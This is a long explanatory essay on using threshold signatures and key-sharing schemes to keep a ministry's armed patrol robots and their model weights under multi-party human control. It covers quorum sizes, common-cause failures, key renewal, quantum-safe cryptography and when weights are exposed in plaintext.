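*Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* (Ray and Saraswathi, 2025) calculates the best threshold for an owner who loses the same amount whether a thief takes his coins or he locks himself out. Raising the threshold makes both the owner and the thief less likely to collect enough signatures. If *a* measures how fast the owner's chances fall and *b* how fast the thief's do, the best fraction of signatures to require is √((*b* − *a*)/(*ab*)). With *a* = 1 and *b* = 2.5, that is about 77 percent, or roughly four of five.

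In this model, an owner who protects his keys better should require more of them rather than fewer, because each additional signature then hinders a thief more but burdens the owner no more than before. The owner should also require more keys if they become easier for him to reach. If the ministry's holders all had secure phones and took turns on call, the designers could require four approvals instead of three.

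### When holders fail together

All of these figures, like those for a warhead's two strong links, assume that failures are independent. That assumption is wrong for what engineers call a common-cause failure, in which a single root cause makes several components fail at once (Govardhan Rao, 2026). The NRC, the US nuclear power regulator, has found that when something at a plant falls below standard, the potential for such failures often contributes substantially to the risk.

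Redundant systems in nuclear forces have also failed together. *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) reports that in October 2010 a launch control center in Wyoming lost communication with 50 Minuteman missiles for nearly 45 minutes. Each center normally controls ten missiles, so five centers should have provided plenty of redundancy. But according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, several centers dropped out of the network together, until crews isolated the problem and moved all 50 missiles to one center. The Air Force said the missiles' ability to fight was never affected.

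Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that something captures all five of the ministry's holders at once, such as a malicious update to software they all use or a law that lets the minister replace them overnight. No choice of *k* can then bring the chance of misuse below 1 percent. It is 3.2 percent with two required approvals, 1.1 percent with three, and 1.0 percent with four or five.

Adding holders doesn't help much either. Past a modest quorum, their independence matters more than their number. If the holders were independent, a five-of-nine gate would cut the chance of misuse from 0.116 percent to 0.003 percent. With the common cause included, the chance falls only from 1.1 to 1.0 percent. Keeping the original five holders and halving the common cause would bring it down to about 0.6 percent.

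In *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, makes a similar point about cryptocurrency. Many networks that run on Ethereum have a security council whose members can jointly override the software. If each member independently has a 10 percent chance of failing, he calculates, a four-of-seven council goes wrong 0.27 percent of the time. A six-of-eight council forces through a wrong result only 0.002 percent of the time, but it is unable to correct a fault 3.8 percent of the time. He warns that real members are not independent, because they might collude or be compromised by the same hacker.

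His partial remedy is to require that enough members to block a decision come from outside the organization that runs the network. A three-of-five gate would need at least three outsiders, so the ministry could appoint no more than two holders. With four of five, two outsiders would be enough to block, but the ministry would then appoint the other three holders and could stop any request it disliked, including one from a court or parliament.

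Key holders can also stop being independent of one another without any change in the rules. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, surveys who can order the use of nuclear weapons in different countries. In China, the heads of two committees are believed to have to agree, but one man headed both when he wrote. Israel may require the prime minister and the defense minister to agree. Prime ministers there have often held both posts, and when this happens another minister reportedly takes over the second role. A quorum gate needs a similar rule for a key-holding judge who joins the cabinet.

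### Policing, defense and deadlines

A high *k* is most practical for police work. A ministry that wants robots at a planned demonstration can usually ask the key holders days ahead, and it can send human officers if they refuse. The danger is that someone misuses the robots to shoot at the crowd or keep a defeated government in office. Either misuse could easily be more than 19 times as bad as a canceled patrol, which would justify requiring four of five holders to agree.

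During an invasion, failing to unlock the system becomes the greater danger, because the country could lose its independence and the holders may have only minutes to answer. The deadline can matter more than the number of holders who must agree. If the holders have a day to respond, each has perhaps a 1 percent chance of being unreachable, and a three-of-five gate will fail about once in 100,000 requests. If they have ten minutes in the middle of the night, that chance might be 30 percent, and the same gate will fail about once in six requests.

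The Minuteman force has deadlines like these and uses a low quorum. Two separate crews must vote to launch, according to Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*. There are five launch centers for every 50 missiles, so this resembles a two-of-five gate. But the quorum isn't the only barrier, because the crews also need a launch code from outside, which they receive only after the president authorizes an attack.

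A ministry could set a lower quorum for its border defenses than for its police robots. But if both fleets run the same weights, the lower quorum effectively applies to both, because anyone who unlocks the weights for the border can load them into police robots. The designers would have to use a different model for each fleet or rely on signed permissions that limit where each robot may operate.

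Wellerstein describes American proposals that would require a president to get the consent of Congress, or of a committee of its leaders, before using nuclear weapons first, but would leave him free to retaliate. He asks whether a single act of nuclear terrorism would give the president unlimited authority to use them. A rule that required fewer key holders to agree during an invasion would have the same problem, because someone would have to decide whether an invasion had begun, and a minister could treat a border skirmish as one.

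Group size may also affect how people decide. Wellerstein suggests that small groups are more prone to groupthink, while members of large groups may each leave the responsibility to the others. He raises this as a question for social scientists, not as a finding. If he is right, the tenth person to sign may approve a request without reading it because they assume the other nine have read it.

### Dead and jailed holders

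An enemy who knows that a country needs several people's consent to fight can try to kill some of them, which Wellerstein calls "gaming" the system. One answer is to relax the rule when key holders can't be reached. Wellerstein describes a proposal by Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter, then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, under which the president would need consent from the next two people in the line of succession, but could act alone if nobody could reach them in reasonable time during a crisis. An enemy would then have less reason to kill them, because their deaths would not prevent retaliation.

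The same rule does harm when a president wants to misuse the weapons, because he can make two people hard to reach instead of having to persuade them. The plotters of August 1991 did much the same to Gorbachev when they cut his telephone lines.

A gate meant to restrain the minister therefore has to count a missing holder as a refusal. If he jails three of the five, the robots stay off, and he still has to threaten or otherwise pressure three holders into cooperating. But an invader could then switch off the country's robots by killing three holders. Designers can make that harder by placing the holders in different cities and not publishing their locations, but the rule cannot favor the government over the invader, because the gate cannot detect why a holder is silent.

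### Emergency overrides and standby holders

Governments will want a way to open the gate when the key holders cannot act, but the obvious choice, an override key for a trusted duty officer, makes misuse much more likely. If the officer has the same 5 percent chance of being compromised as each key holder, the chance of misuse in a three-of-five gate rises from 0.116 percent to 5.1 percent. The real risk is higher, because an attacker who knows about the override will concentrate on the officer. If the minister holds the override himself, the other keys do not restrain him at all, just as the Minuteman launch code offered no protection if it was really eight zeros.

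An override used for good reasons has the same drawback. Brooks (2026) reports in *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* that the security council of Arbitrum, a network that runs on Ethereum, used emergency powers to recover $30 million linked to a hack of the Binance exchange. Its use of those powers revived doubts about who controls a network that is supposed to have no central authority.

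Adding standby holders without raising *k*, the number who must agree, makes misuse more likely. Four standby holders turn a three-of-five gate into three of nine. The chance that too few people are reachable falls to about one in 39 million, but the chance of misuse rises from 0.116 percent to 0.84 percent, because an attacker can now collect the three shares from any of nine people instead of five.

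To avoid this, designers could keep the standby shares inactive until the regular holders stop responding. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* relays an account of a similar arrangement for Minuteman missiles, in which crews must answer a prompt every six hours. If they don't respond within ten minutes, the missiles begin listening for a launch command from an aircraft, though they don't launch by themselves. This suits a force that expects its crews to die in a surprise attack. It works poorly when the keys are meant to restrain a minister, because he could activate the standby shares by cutting off the regular holders. The standby holders would therefore have to be at least as independent of him as the people they replace.

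*Asynchronous Authentication* (2023) considers wallets with ordinary keys, which are equally likely to be lost or leaked, and a few weak keys, which are lost 30 percent of the time but never leak. The best design accepts either a simple majority of the ordinary keys or any one of the weak ones. Accepting a single weak key is safe only because it can never leak, and no official can guarantee that about an override key.

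The rule could also lower *k* after a delay. Ray and Saraswathi find that a bitcoin owner should usually do this, because he is likely to lose some of his keys over the years. But a minister facing a gate with this rule would only have to wait for *k* to fall. The paper also finds that the threshold should rise over time if the attacker's chances grow much faster than the owner's shrink. A slow takeover of a state, in which the minister replaces one holder after another, looks more like that case.

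The holders could instead approve some uses in advance, much as presidents have delegated some nuclear authority. *Understanding Cyber Conflict* describes the discomfort of authorizing military action without knowing exactly when or how it will happen. Key holders could limit that discomfort by signing a narrow permission, such as one that lets 500 named robots operate within 20 kilometers of the border for 48 hours after activation. The ministry could activate the permission even without an invasion, so it should cover only actions the holders would accept in peacetime. But unlike an override key, it would not let the ministry use the robots against a crowd in the capital.

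### A lower quorum for switching off

Stopping robots is usually less dangerous than starting them, so it can require fewer key holders to agree. The holders need a separate joint key for this. With a two-of-five stop key, a proper order to stop would fail only 0.003 percent of the time because too few holders were available, but compromised holders could wrongly halt the robots 2.26 percent of the time.

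Requiring many key holders to agree before they can stop something can make a system less safe. L2BEAT is a site that rates the security of networks on Ethereum, and its *Stages update* discusses designs in which a council must step in to prevent a theft. Four members can block a 10-of-13 council by refusing, and under a 13-of-13 rule a thief would need to bribe only one. Under the rules in L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update*, a council can protect users against censorship with less than a quarter of its votes, but a false withdrawal would take at least three quarters.

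The most cautious version lets any one holder stop the robots. With five holders, the chance that at least one is compromised is 22.6 percent, which would be intolerable if the stop were permanent. Buterin proposes a milder power for security councils, in which any single member could delay withdrawals by a week or two to give the others time to act. Similarly, several launch centers in the Minuteman system can together override one that tries to block an authorized launch. In the ministry's gate, one holder might pause the robots for an hour, and three could end the pause early. Each holder would need a limit on the number of pauses, or a stubborn one could keep the robots stopped permanently.

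A stop order works only if the robots receive it, and a minister who expects one can switch off their radios. Permissions that expire are more reliable because nobody has to send anything to stop the robots. If the holders approve one day at a time, three of the five can end the deployment by declining to renew it, and robots that are out of contact stop at midnight, provided their hardware enforces the deadline. But an invader who jammed the radios for a day would also shut down the border robots, so their permissions would have to last longer than those of the police robots.

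## How are keys renewed when shares are lost, stolen or outdated?

The interior ministry's patrol robots may stay in service for 20 years. In that time some of the five key holders will retire or die, one may lose the device that stores her share, and a thief may copy another share without anyone noticing. The holders can respond in four ways.

| Operation | What changes | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
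| Share refresh | All the shares, but not the key or the holders | On a schedule, and when a thief may have copied one or two shares |
| Share recovery | Nothing, since one holder gets her old share back | When a holder loses her share |
| Resharing | The holders, and possibly *k* and *n* | When a holder leaves, or the designers want a different quorum |
| Key replacement | The private key and the public key | When three or more shares may have leaked, fewer than three survive, or the cryptography is becoming unsafe |

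Only key replacement requires any change to the robots or their encrypted files. The other three operations leave the public key as it was.

### Refreshing the shares

In plain secret sharing, shares never expire, so a thief can steal one this year, another in five years and a third in ten, and still combine them into the key. Herzberg, Jarecki, Krawczyk and Yung (1995), in *Proactive Secret Sharing*, proposed dividing time into periods and giving the holders new shares of the same key at the start of each.

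To do this, the holders add a second curve to the one that hides the secret. The second curve has a height of zero at x = 0, so the secret stays the same. In the earlier example modulo 17, the secret was 5 and the shares were 10, 2, 15, 15 and 2. If the holders add x + 4x², whose heights are 5, 1, 5, 0 and 3, the new shares are 15, 3, 3, 15 and 5. (The fourth holder's share stays the same by chance, which practically never happens at real key sizes.)

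With the weights 3, −3 and 1, the first three holders now get 45 − 9 + 3 = 39, which is still 5 modulo 17. Suppose a thief copied the first holder's old share, 10, before the refresh and steals the other two holders' new shares, both 3, afterwards. He gets 30 − 9 + 3 = 24, which is 7 modulo 17, the wrong key.

Anyone who knew the added curve could update a stolen share, so the holders create it jointly. Each holder picks a curve that is zero at x = 0 and privately sends every other holder its height at the recipient's number, as in distributed key generation. The added curve is the sum of these curves, and nobody knows all of it. Feldman's test also shows whether a holder has tried to change the secret. Each curve's constant term should be zero, so the published value for that term must be 1, because any number to the power of zero is 1.

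The thief therefore has to steal three shares within one refresh period. Suppose he has a 5 percent chance each year of copying any given holder's share, independently of the others. Without refreshes, he has a 32 percent chance of collecting at least three of the five shares within ten years. Refreshing yearly cuts this to 1.2 percent, and refreshing monthly to about 0.01 percent.

These figures assume that the thief copies a share once and then loses access. If he has spyware on a holder's device during the refresh, or the holder is working for him, he gets the new share as well as the old one. Holders should therefore reinstall their devices' software before a refresh to remove any spyware.

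A refresh can also destroy the key if holders erase their old shares too early. Suppose three of the five holders erase theirs, but only two holders have received valid new ones. The two remaining old shares cannot be combined with the two new ones, so the key is lost. Each holder should erase the old share only after all five confirm that the new shares pass the tests.

### Recovering one lost share

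Any three holders can calculate a colleague's lost share, because three points determine the whole curve. But if they sent her their shares, she could calculate the key too. Herzberg and colleagues avoid this by having the helpers first add a random curve to the original one. The random curve is zero at her number, which leaves her share unchanged.

Suppose the fourth holder loses her new share, 15. The first three holders jointly create a curve that is zero at x = 4 and has heights of 8, 9 and 12 at their own numbers. Each adds their height to their share (15, 3 and 3 respectively) and sends her the result, so she receives 6, 12 and 15. She multiplies these by the weights for x = 4, which are 1, −3 and 3, and adds the products to recover her share: 6 − 36 + 45 = 15. If she uses the same three results to calculate the key at x = 0, she gets 14 instead of 5.

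Recovery gives her the same share she had before. If she left her device on a train, whoever found it may have that share too, so the holders should also refresh their shares.

The method, which Moti Yung and three others published in 1995, needs at least *k* surviving shares. It could not have saved the 2025 election of the International Association for Cryptologic Research, which required all three trustees' parts of the key, after Yung, one of the trustees, lost his.

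### Handing the key to new holders

When a judge leaves office, her successor needs a share that works with the others, and the judge's own share should stop working. Resharing does both without reassembling the key. Each of three old holders uses a fresh curve to split their share among the new group. Every new holder multiplies the three pieces they receive by 3, −3 and 1, then adds the results to get their new share. The key these shares encode is still the old one, because 3 × 15 − 3 × 3 + 3 = 39, which is 5 modulo 17. The fresh curves can have a different degree, so the new group could require four of seven holders.

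The departing judge should erase her old share, but, like a trusted dealer, she cannot prove that she has. One old share is harmless by itself, but three from the same period can still reconstruct the key, however many times the current holders have refreshed or reshared since.

Replacing holders one at a time and resharing the key at each departure helps if each holder keeps only the share they have when they leave, because shares from different periods can't be combined. It doesn't help if three colleagues all save their shares in the same year.

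Whoever can order a resharing can choose the new holders, and so controls the key. The minister cannot reshare the key without three current holders, but he may not need to bribe them. If the law requires holders to carry out a valid order, he can order them to reshare the key among five of his own appointees.

Resharing should therefore be harder to authorize than using the robots. A reasonable rule would let each institution replace only its own holder, and would require both the court and parliament to confirm every change. Four of the five current holders would have to take part, the new names would have to be announced publicly some weeks ahead, and no more than two holders could be replaced in any 12 months. The minister would then need at least a year to install three friendly holders.

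The holders' devices can enforce this rule by refusing to reshare without signed consent from the institutions. That stops honest holders from obeying an improper order, but three dishonest ones can still write down their shares and pool them. A scheduled refresh doesn't need this consent because the holders stay the same.

### What a new key cannot lock

If three shares have leaked, the holders have to create a new key by repeating the distributed key generation. The engineers can then lock the robots' data key under the new public key. But the weights file and its data key are still the same, so someone with a saved copy of the old locked data key and access to the three leaked shares can recover the data key and open every robot's file.

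The engineers therefore also have to encrypt the weights with a new data key and overwrite the file on all 10,000 robots. This protects later versions of the model, but it does nothing about a copy of the old version that someone has already made, or about an old data key that someone saved when the holders last released it.

Replacing the signing key can do more, because a signature works only while machines accept it. If every robot stops trusting the old public key, the leaked shares become useless. However, a robot that misses the update, or that someone can roll back to older firmware, will still accept signatures made with those shares.

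Nuclear weapons are like the signing case. Staff can recode a weapon's permissive action link so that the old code no longer works. They can do this when people who knew the code change jobs or when they suspect a leak. Nobody can have an earlier copy of the warhead that still accepts the old code, so the change takes full effect once staff have recoded every weapon.

Recoding creates a chance to steal codes, since people have to carry the new ones to the weapons. In 2001 Sandia completed the Code Management System, which lets staff recode American weapons while the codes stay encrypted end to end. The ministry's holders need similar protection for the numbers they exchange during a refresh. But recoding a PAL serves the central command that issues the codes, which doesn't ask anyone outside it.

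### The internet's root key

The best public record of people renewing a shared key over many years comes from the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates internet names into numerical addresses. An extension called DNSSEC lets computers check signatures on the answers. These signatures trace back to a single root key. Staff of IANA, part of the internet coordinating body ICANN, use this key in ceremonies about four times a year, usually to sign the working keys for a three-month period.

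IANA keeps the root key in hardware security modules (sealed, tamper-resistant devices) at one site in California and another in Virginia. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), switching on a module takes three of seven "Crypto Officers." They must come from separate organizations and have no ties to ICANN, the ICANN affiliate that runs IANA, or Verisign, which maintains the root zone. Other people hold recovery shares.

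The officers' cards activate the module, but the whole key is inside it. The quorum is therefore enforced only if the device works as designed, whereas in a threshold signature scheme no device contains the whole key. US officials considered having several operators each hold a fragment of the key instead.

Key holders change routinely. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists 14 replacements between May 2022 and November 2025, along with new cards, new modules and the destruction of old ones. A quorum gate would probably have similar turnover, so its designers should treat resharing as a normal event.

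In February 2020, the day before a key ceremony in California, staff found that the lock on a safe had failed. Davies (2020), in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, told participants that staff could not reach the safe's contents and might have to move the ceremony to the other site. According to The Register (2020), a locksmith then drilled out the lock. Davies (2020), in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC*, announced that the safe was open, and the ceremony took place four days late. The delay did no harm because IANA signs the working keys well in advance.

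Two months later the pandemic kept the officers at home. dig.watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* describes how four of them sent staff the keys to their safe deposit boxes so that staff could stand in for them. IANA had also considered drilling the boxes open. Sergey Myasoedov had objected on a mailing list that using the credentials without their holders "will shatter confidence" in the system. The staff signed nine months of working keys instead of three to avoid having to repeat this soon.

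The emergency measure kept the internet's signatures valid, but it showed that the operator could collect enough credentials to act without the holders present. A ministry could use a similar emergency to ask its key holders for their shares. The holders can avoid handing them over by approving requests remotely from devices they keep.

### A key change 21 months in the making

IANA has replaced the root key twice, in October 2018 and on October 11, 2026. The second change took longer than planned. IANA generated a successor in April 2023 but, according to ICANN, had to generate another in April 2024 because of an upgrade to new security modules.

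Computers that check root signatures need a copy of the new public key before the old one is retired. According to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, the new key appeared in the root zone on January 11, 2025, 21 months before the switch. Computers that update automatically could accept it only after detecting it there for 30 days. By ICANN's count, more than 95 percent of the computers that report their status had adopted it before the switch.

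JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) relays ICANN's October 15 announcement that the root zone's switch to a new key had gone as planned and that ICANN was looking into reports of affected systems. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found no major disruption, but one administrator reported that email was stuck on older Ubuntu servers, and a user's ASUS router had only the old key. IANA plans to revoke the old key in January 2027 and delete it in April.

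If 5 percent of the ministry's 10,000 robots missed a new public key, those 500 would reject valid orders signed with the new key. A long overlap, during which robots accept both the old and new keys, would reduce that number, but it would also let anyone who had stolen the old key keep using it. After a theft, the ministry would have to choose between disabling some of its robots and leaving them open to the thief's orders.

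### Which schemes a quantum computer would break

Threshold ElGamal and Schnorr signatures, including FROST, rely on the difficulty of finding an exponent from a power, and RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems. An attacker with such a computer could calculate the private key from the public key without any shares, so choosing a higher *k*, refreshing or resharing would not help.

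Shamir's scheme would still protect the secret, however much computing power a thief had. The 256-bit data key would also remain safe against known attacks. The weak points are the public-key layer around the data key and Feldman's published values.

A thief can copy an encrypted file and its locked data key now and open them later, once he has a computer that can break the encryption. Bellovin notes in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US, has secrets to protect for 75 years or more. A model's weights lose their value much sooner if open models keep catching up within months. The code that drives a robot's motors and trigger mechanism could matter for as long as the robot works. Signatures are less exposed to this risk, because robots that have switched to a new signature scheme will reject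 orders forged under the old one.

NIST published its main quantum-safe standards in 2024, including ML-KEM, which protects keys in transit, and ML-DSA, which makes signatures. Both rest on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The ordinary versions are ready to use, but it is hard to build versions that split the private key among several holders. An ML-DSA signer discards any attempt that would leak information about the private key and tries again. A single signer can check for leaks privately, but a group has to do so using numbers that no member may see. In ML-KEM, the holders' partial results could leak their shares if released exactly. Threshold versions of both are still at the proposal stage.

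### The lattice results of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published lattice results that its AI had found, including a new quantum attack on the structured lattices that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, explains that the attack matters mainly for how security grows with size. If designers enlarged each structured component, the system would become harder to break much more slowly than experts had believed. But the two standards keep that size fixed at 256 and add more components.

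The attack is far slower against the current standards than older attacks that are already impractical. CIRG estimates that it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even at the lowest security level. The group expects improvements but does not know whether they will reduce the computation needed to break the standards. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers, and none on unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but give attackers less structure to exploit. Other results from the same research strengthened the theory behind unstructured lattices.

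NIST (2026) responded on December 3 that it "remains confident" in its quantum-safe standards and urged organizations to adopt them faster. CIRG also advised continuing the move to these standards, choosing the highest security level an application can support, and combining schemes that rest on different mathematics. A quorum gate can follow this cautious advice more easily than a busy website because it handles few requests, and the larger keys of unstructured lattices would hardly matter next to a 4-gigabyte file.

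### A more urgent warning about elliptic curves

On December 2, US agencies disclosed that AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, though the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. This separate warning may matter more for gates that designers build now. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, cautions against confusing these unpublished findings with the lattice results.

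The NSA told operators of classified and military systems to look for several older methods, including most 256-bit elliptic curves. An elliptic curve is a compact setting for the arithmetic with powers that ElGamal and Schnorr use. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that someone has found an attack on these curves that runs on ordinary computers. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the guidance does not describe the listed methods as broken, and that the NSA had not approved any of them for those systems anyway. The inference is plausible, but the evidence that would settle it is still secret.

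If he is right, many threshold schemes have a problem even before quantum computers arrive. Four of the five curves in FROST's specification are about this size, as are the curves in most practical versions of threshold ElGamal. The NSA accepts a larger curve, P-384, as a stopgap, and designers can move these schemes to it without changing how the holders work together. The NSA also accepts 3,072-bit RSA keys, but these are harder to set up without a dealer, because the holders must jointly create the product of two primes without any of them learning the primes.

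The warning also complicates the plan for replacing the root key. Domain Brief reports that ICANN intends to generate the next root key in 2027 with an elliptic-curve method and retire RSA in 2029. ICANN settled on this plan before the warning.

### Quantum-safe approval without a joint key

The ministry could build a quantum-safe gate before threshold versions of the new standards are ready. An engineer would split each data key into five Shamir shares and encrypt each share under a different holder's ML-KEM key. To approve a request, a holder would decrypt her share and send it, re-encrypted, to the robot, which would combine any three shares to recover the data key. Combining them on the robot adds little risk, because it ends up with the data key either way. At ML-KEM's highest security level, the five encrypted shares take up about 8 kilobytes in total.

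The drawback of this design is that it has no joint key to refresh or reshare. A thief who steals one holder's private key can open her shares of every old file, and he can take years to steal the other two keys he needs. When a holder leaves, someone has to encrypt a new share for her successor for every file still in use. The design therefore suits models that the ministry replaces often. For signatures, each robot could check three separate ML-DSA signatures against a list of the five holders' public keys, but it would need a new list whenever a holder changed.

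The engineer could derive each data key from two random secrets, one encrypted under a threshold scheme on P-384 and the other split into shares protected with ML-KEM. A thief would then have to break both protections to get the key, so a flaw in ML-KEM's newer mathematics would not be enough to expose it.

The US timetable for moving to quantum-safe cryptography is getting shorter. Matishak and Martin report that a presidential order of June 2026 requires the most important US government systems to adopt quantum-safe key protection by 2030 and quantum-safe signatures by 2031. NIST had planned to disallow the older methods by 2035, but according to Soghoian it will soon publish a faster schedule. Robots the ministry buys today could still be in service on any of these dates. If their chips can check only the older signatures and the checking code is permanently built in, the ministry will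 have to replace the chips.

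## When are the weights readable, and what does one unlock give away?

The holders' key protects the patrol robots' weights only while the weights are encrypted. Renewing the key does not secure a readable (plaintext) copy that somebody already has. Such copies exist at many points in a model's life, most of which come before the holders have anything to approve.

### Before there is a lock

The interior ministry's contractor has to train the model before anyone can lock it. In each round of training, a computer runs the model on some examples and measures how wrong the outputs are. It then works out how a small change in each of the 8 billion weights would alter the error, and adjusts them all slightly. Training takes many thousands of rounds, and each one needs the current value of every weight. Ordinary encryption hides those values, so the computer can't train the model while its weights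 are encrypted that way. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are far too slow to train a model this large.

The contractor also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model, so that a crash doesn't erase weeks of work. At 16 bits per weight, each copy is 16 gigabytes, so 50 of them make 800 gigabytes of readable models. The last few may patrol almost as well as the finished version.

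Next, testers evaluate the model, for example to see whether it mistakes a crutch for a rifle. They often copy it to other machines to do this. Engineers may then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples, such as footage from the ministry's own city. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the weights in the same way as the original training, so it also needs them in plaintext.

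Finally, the engineers compress the model for the robot by rounding each weight to 4 bits. The compression program reads the 16-gigabyte original and writes a new 4-gigabyte file, also in plaintext, which the engineers test on the robot's type of chip. Somebody encrypts the new file only after that test. By then the contractor has a complete working model in two sizes, and no key holder has approved anything.

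Most of the people doing this work don't need to see the weights, though the machines need them in plaintext. In a study of weight security based on interviews with about 30 experts, the research organization RAND (2024) suggests letting researchers fine-tune a model through a restricted interface. A researcher sends in an input and gets back the output of the model's last layer. She then sends in a correction to that output and gets back the matching correction to the input, without seeing the weights.

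Such interfaces are easy to get wrong. RAND points out that a command for reading a single weight will reveal the whole model if someone runs it often enough. Much of the popular software for debugging and studying models also needs full access to the weights. Someone also has to run the machines behind the interface. For the patrol robots, that is the contractor, whose administrators can read whatever is on those machines.

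### From the delivery truck to the scrapyard

Encryption works best during distribution. The encrypted file can cross a public network or be carried by a mechanic on a memory card, and a thief who copies it on the way can't use it without the data key.

When a robot starts, it decrypts the weights into working memory, because its chip has to multiply the camera data by the unencrypted weights. While the robot patrols, anyone with full control of an ordinary onboard computer can copy the weights from memory. The computer may also save them to its drive by accident, since some systems write the contents of memory there after a crash so that engineers can examine them. Sealed hardware can make this copying harder.

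For each update, the contractor repeats training, testing and compression, which leaves another set of readable copies. Old copies still work as well as before, so a thief with last year's model loses very little if the new one is only slightly better at recognizing people in the rain.

Repairs give a thief a good opportunity to copy the weights. To check that a robot patrols properly, a mechanic has to unlock its model in a workshop, where he has time to attach instruments to the circuits. Designers could reduce this risk by giving workshops a separate test model that runs the cameras and motors but cannot patrol. The mechanic could then test a new wheel without asking three officials to unlock the real model.

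A retired robot still has the encrypted file on its drive. This does no harm as long as the data key stays secret. But if the engineers saved the key on the same drive to make the robot start faster, anyone who buys the robot for scrap can decrypt the file.

### Copies that no one can recall

Encryption at rest protects a file while it is in storage. The key holders cannot take back a data key they have released or weights that a robot has decrypted. RAND cites models from Meta and Mistral as one, or arguably two, cases in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly.

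The time available for stopping a copy depends on its size and on the speed of the connection.

| What someone copies | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 400 kilobytes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small vision model | 50 megabytes | 0.4 seconds | 5 days |
| The patrol robots' model | 4 gigabytes | 32 seconds | 14 months |
| A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each | 140 gigabytes | 19 minutes | 40 years |
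| The data key | 32 bytes | Less than a millionth of a second | 0.3 seconds |

RAND gives the slower speed as an example of a limit for a server where researchers run their own programs on the weights. A laboratory can work within this limit because the results its researchers need are much smaller than the model. The largest models take up a terabyte or more, so a thief would need centuries to copy one out at that speed.

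This defense is weaker for small models. RAND warns that it may no longer be workable if much smaller models become dangerous, and a model that can steer an armed robot is already small. RAND suggests allowing each approved researcher 1 gigabyte of output a month, among other measures. At that rate, one person could copy out the patrol model in four months, and four people working together could do it in one. RAND also advises laboratories to assume that a thief needs only 4 bits per weight, the format the robots already use.

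No practical limit on traffic can protect the data key, because it is only 32 bytes long. A thief who has the encrypted file, which is on every robot, needs only this key to decrypt it. He could photograph the key on a screen or write it down.

The first approval for each version of the model matters most, unless the robots' hardware keeps the key and the weights from leaking. The designers could therefore require four of the five holders to agree before a data key is released, but only three to sign the permission for each day's patrol.

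### Unlocking for one day at a time

Designers can also limit how long each unlock lasts. The robot could keep the weights only in working memory and erase them at midnight, so that it needs the data key again in the morning. This protects the weights if someone steals the robot while it is switched off, but a ministry that saved the data key the first time could still unlock them without the key holders.

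A better version changes the data key after each use. Before shutting down, the robot generates a new random data key, encrypts the weights with it, encrypts the new key with the holders' public key, and erases the old key. The robot can do this without the holders' help. A copy of the old key then no longer decrypts the file on that robot's drive.

The old key still opens any copy of yesterday's file, and the ministry could have made one before the patrol began. The ministry might also alter the robot's software so that it only appears to change the key. Daily unlocking works well against a thief who arrives after the key has changed, but against the robots' owner only if the owner cannot tamper with the hardware.

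### One data key or 10,000

If all 10,000 robots carry the same encrypted file, one data key decrypts it on every robot. The fleet is only as safe as its least protected robot. Suppose the chance that someone extracts the key from any given robot in a year is 1 in 10,000, independently of the others. The chance that someone extracts it from at least one robot that year is 63 percent.

A gang that captures a running robot could therefore unlock any others it steals later. The ministry can get the data key more easily, by asking the holders to unlock one robot for a harmless-sounding trial and extracting the key in its own workshop. It can then send the key to the other 9,999 robots.

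Engineers can encrypt each robot's copy of the weights with a different data key. Encrypting 10,000 copies of 4 gigabytes each takes an ordinary server a few hours. The key holders can then approve 200 robots for a parade without releasing the keys to the other 9,800.

Some similar designs are weaker. The engineers might encrypt the weights once with a single data key, then lock that key separately for each robot's chip. Each robot then receives a different package, but every package contains the same data key, so anyone who extracts it from one robot can decrypt the weights on any other. Or the engineers might calculate each robot's data key from its serial number and one master secret. They then don't have to store 10,000 keys, but anyone who learns the master secret can recreate all of them.

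Even with truly separate keys, all 10,000 files decrypt to the same weights, so a plaintext copy from one unlocked robot works on the rest. Only hardware that rejects software the holders have not signed could stop a technician from loading that copy. Without such hardware, separate keys add little protection against the ministry.

Using a new data key for each version of the model also lets the holders approve one version and refuse the next. They might approve a model that directs lost tourists and later learn that an update also picks out demonstrators. They can refuse to unlock the update if it has its own data key, but if the engineers reused the old key, the ministry already has what it needs to run the update.

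### Encrypted model files

Engineers can build on existing work for part of this. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an encrypted version of Safetensors, a file format developers commonly use to publish and load models. The encrypted version divides a model into blocks of weights called tensors, encrypts each block with its own data key, and locks all of those keys under one master key.

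The start of the file stays readable so that ordinary software can find the blocks, so anyone can see the blocks' names and dimensions. It also contains rules about who may use the model and a digital signature that exposes any change to those rules. To open the file, the loading program sends this part to a key server, along with information about the machine it is running on. If the rules allow it, the server sends back the master key.

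Encrypting the weights mainly makes the model slower to start. In one widely used program, an 8-billion-weight model took 25.6 seconds to load instead of 4.6, then ran at about the same speed as before. When Zhu and colleagues timed the loading of a single large block, decryption took less than a seventh of the time. Most of the rest was spent copying data between parts of memory, which better programming could reduce. The delay would matter little for a patrol robot that starts once a day.

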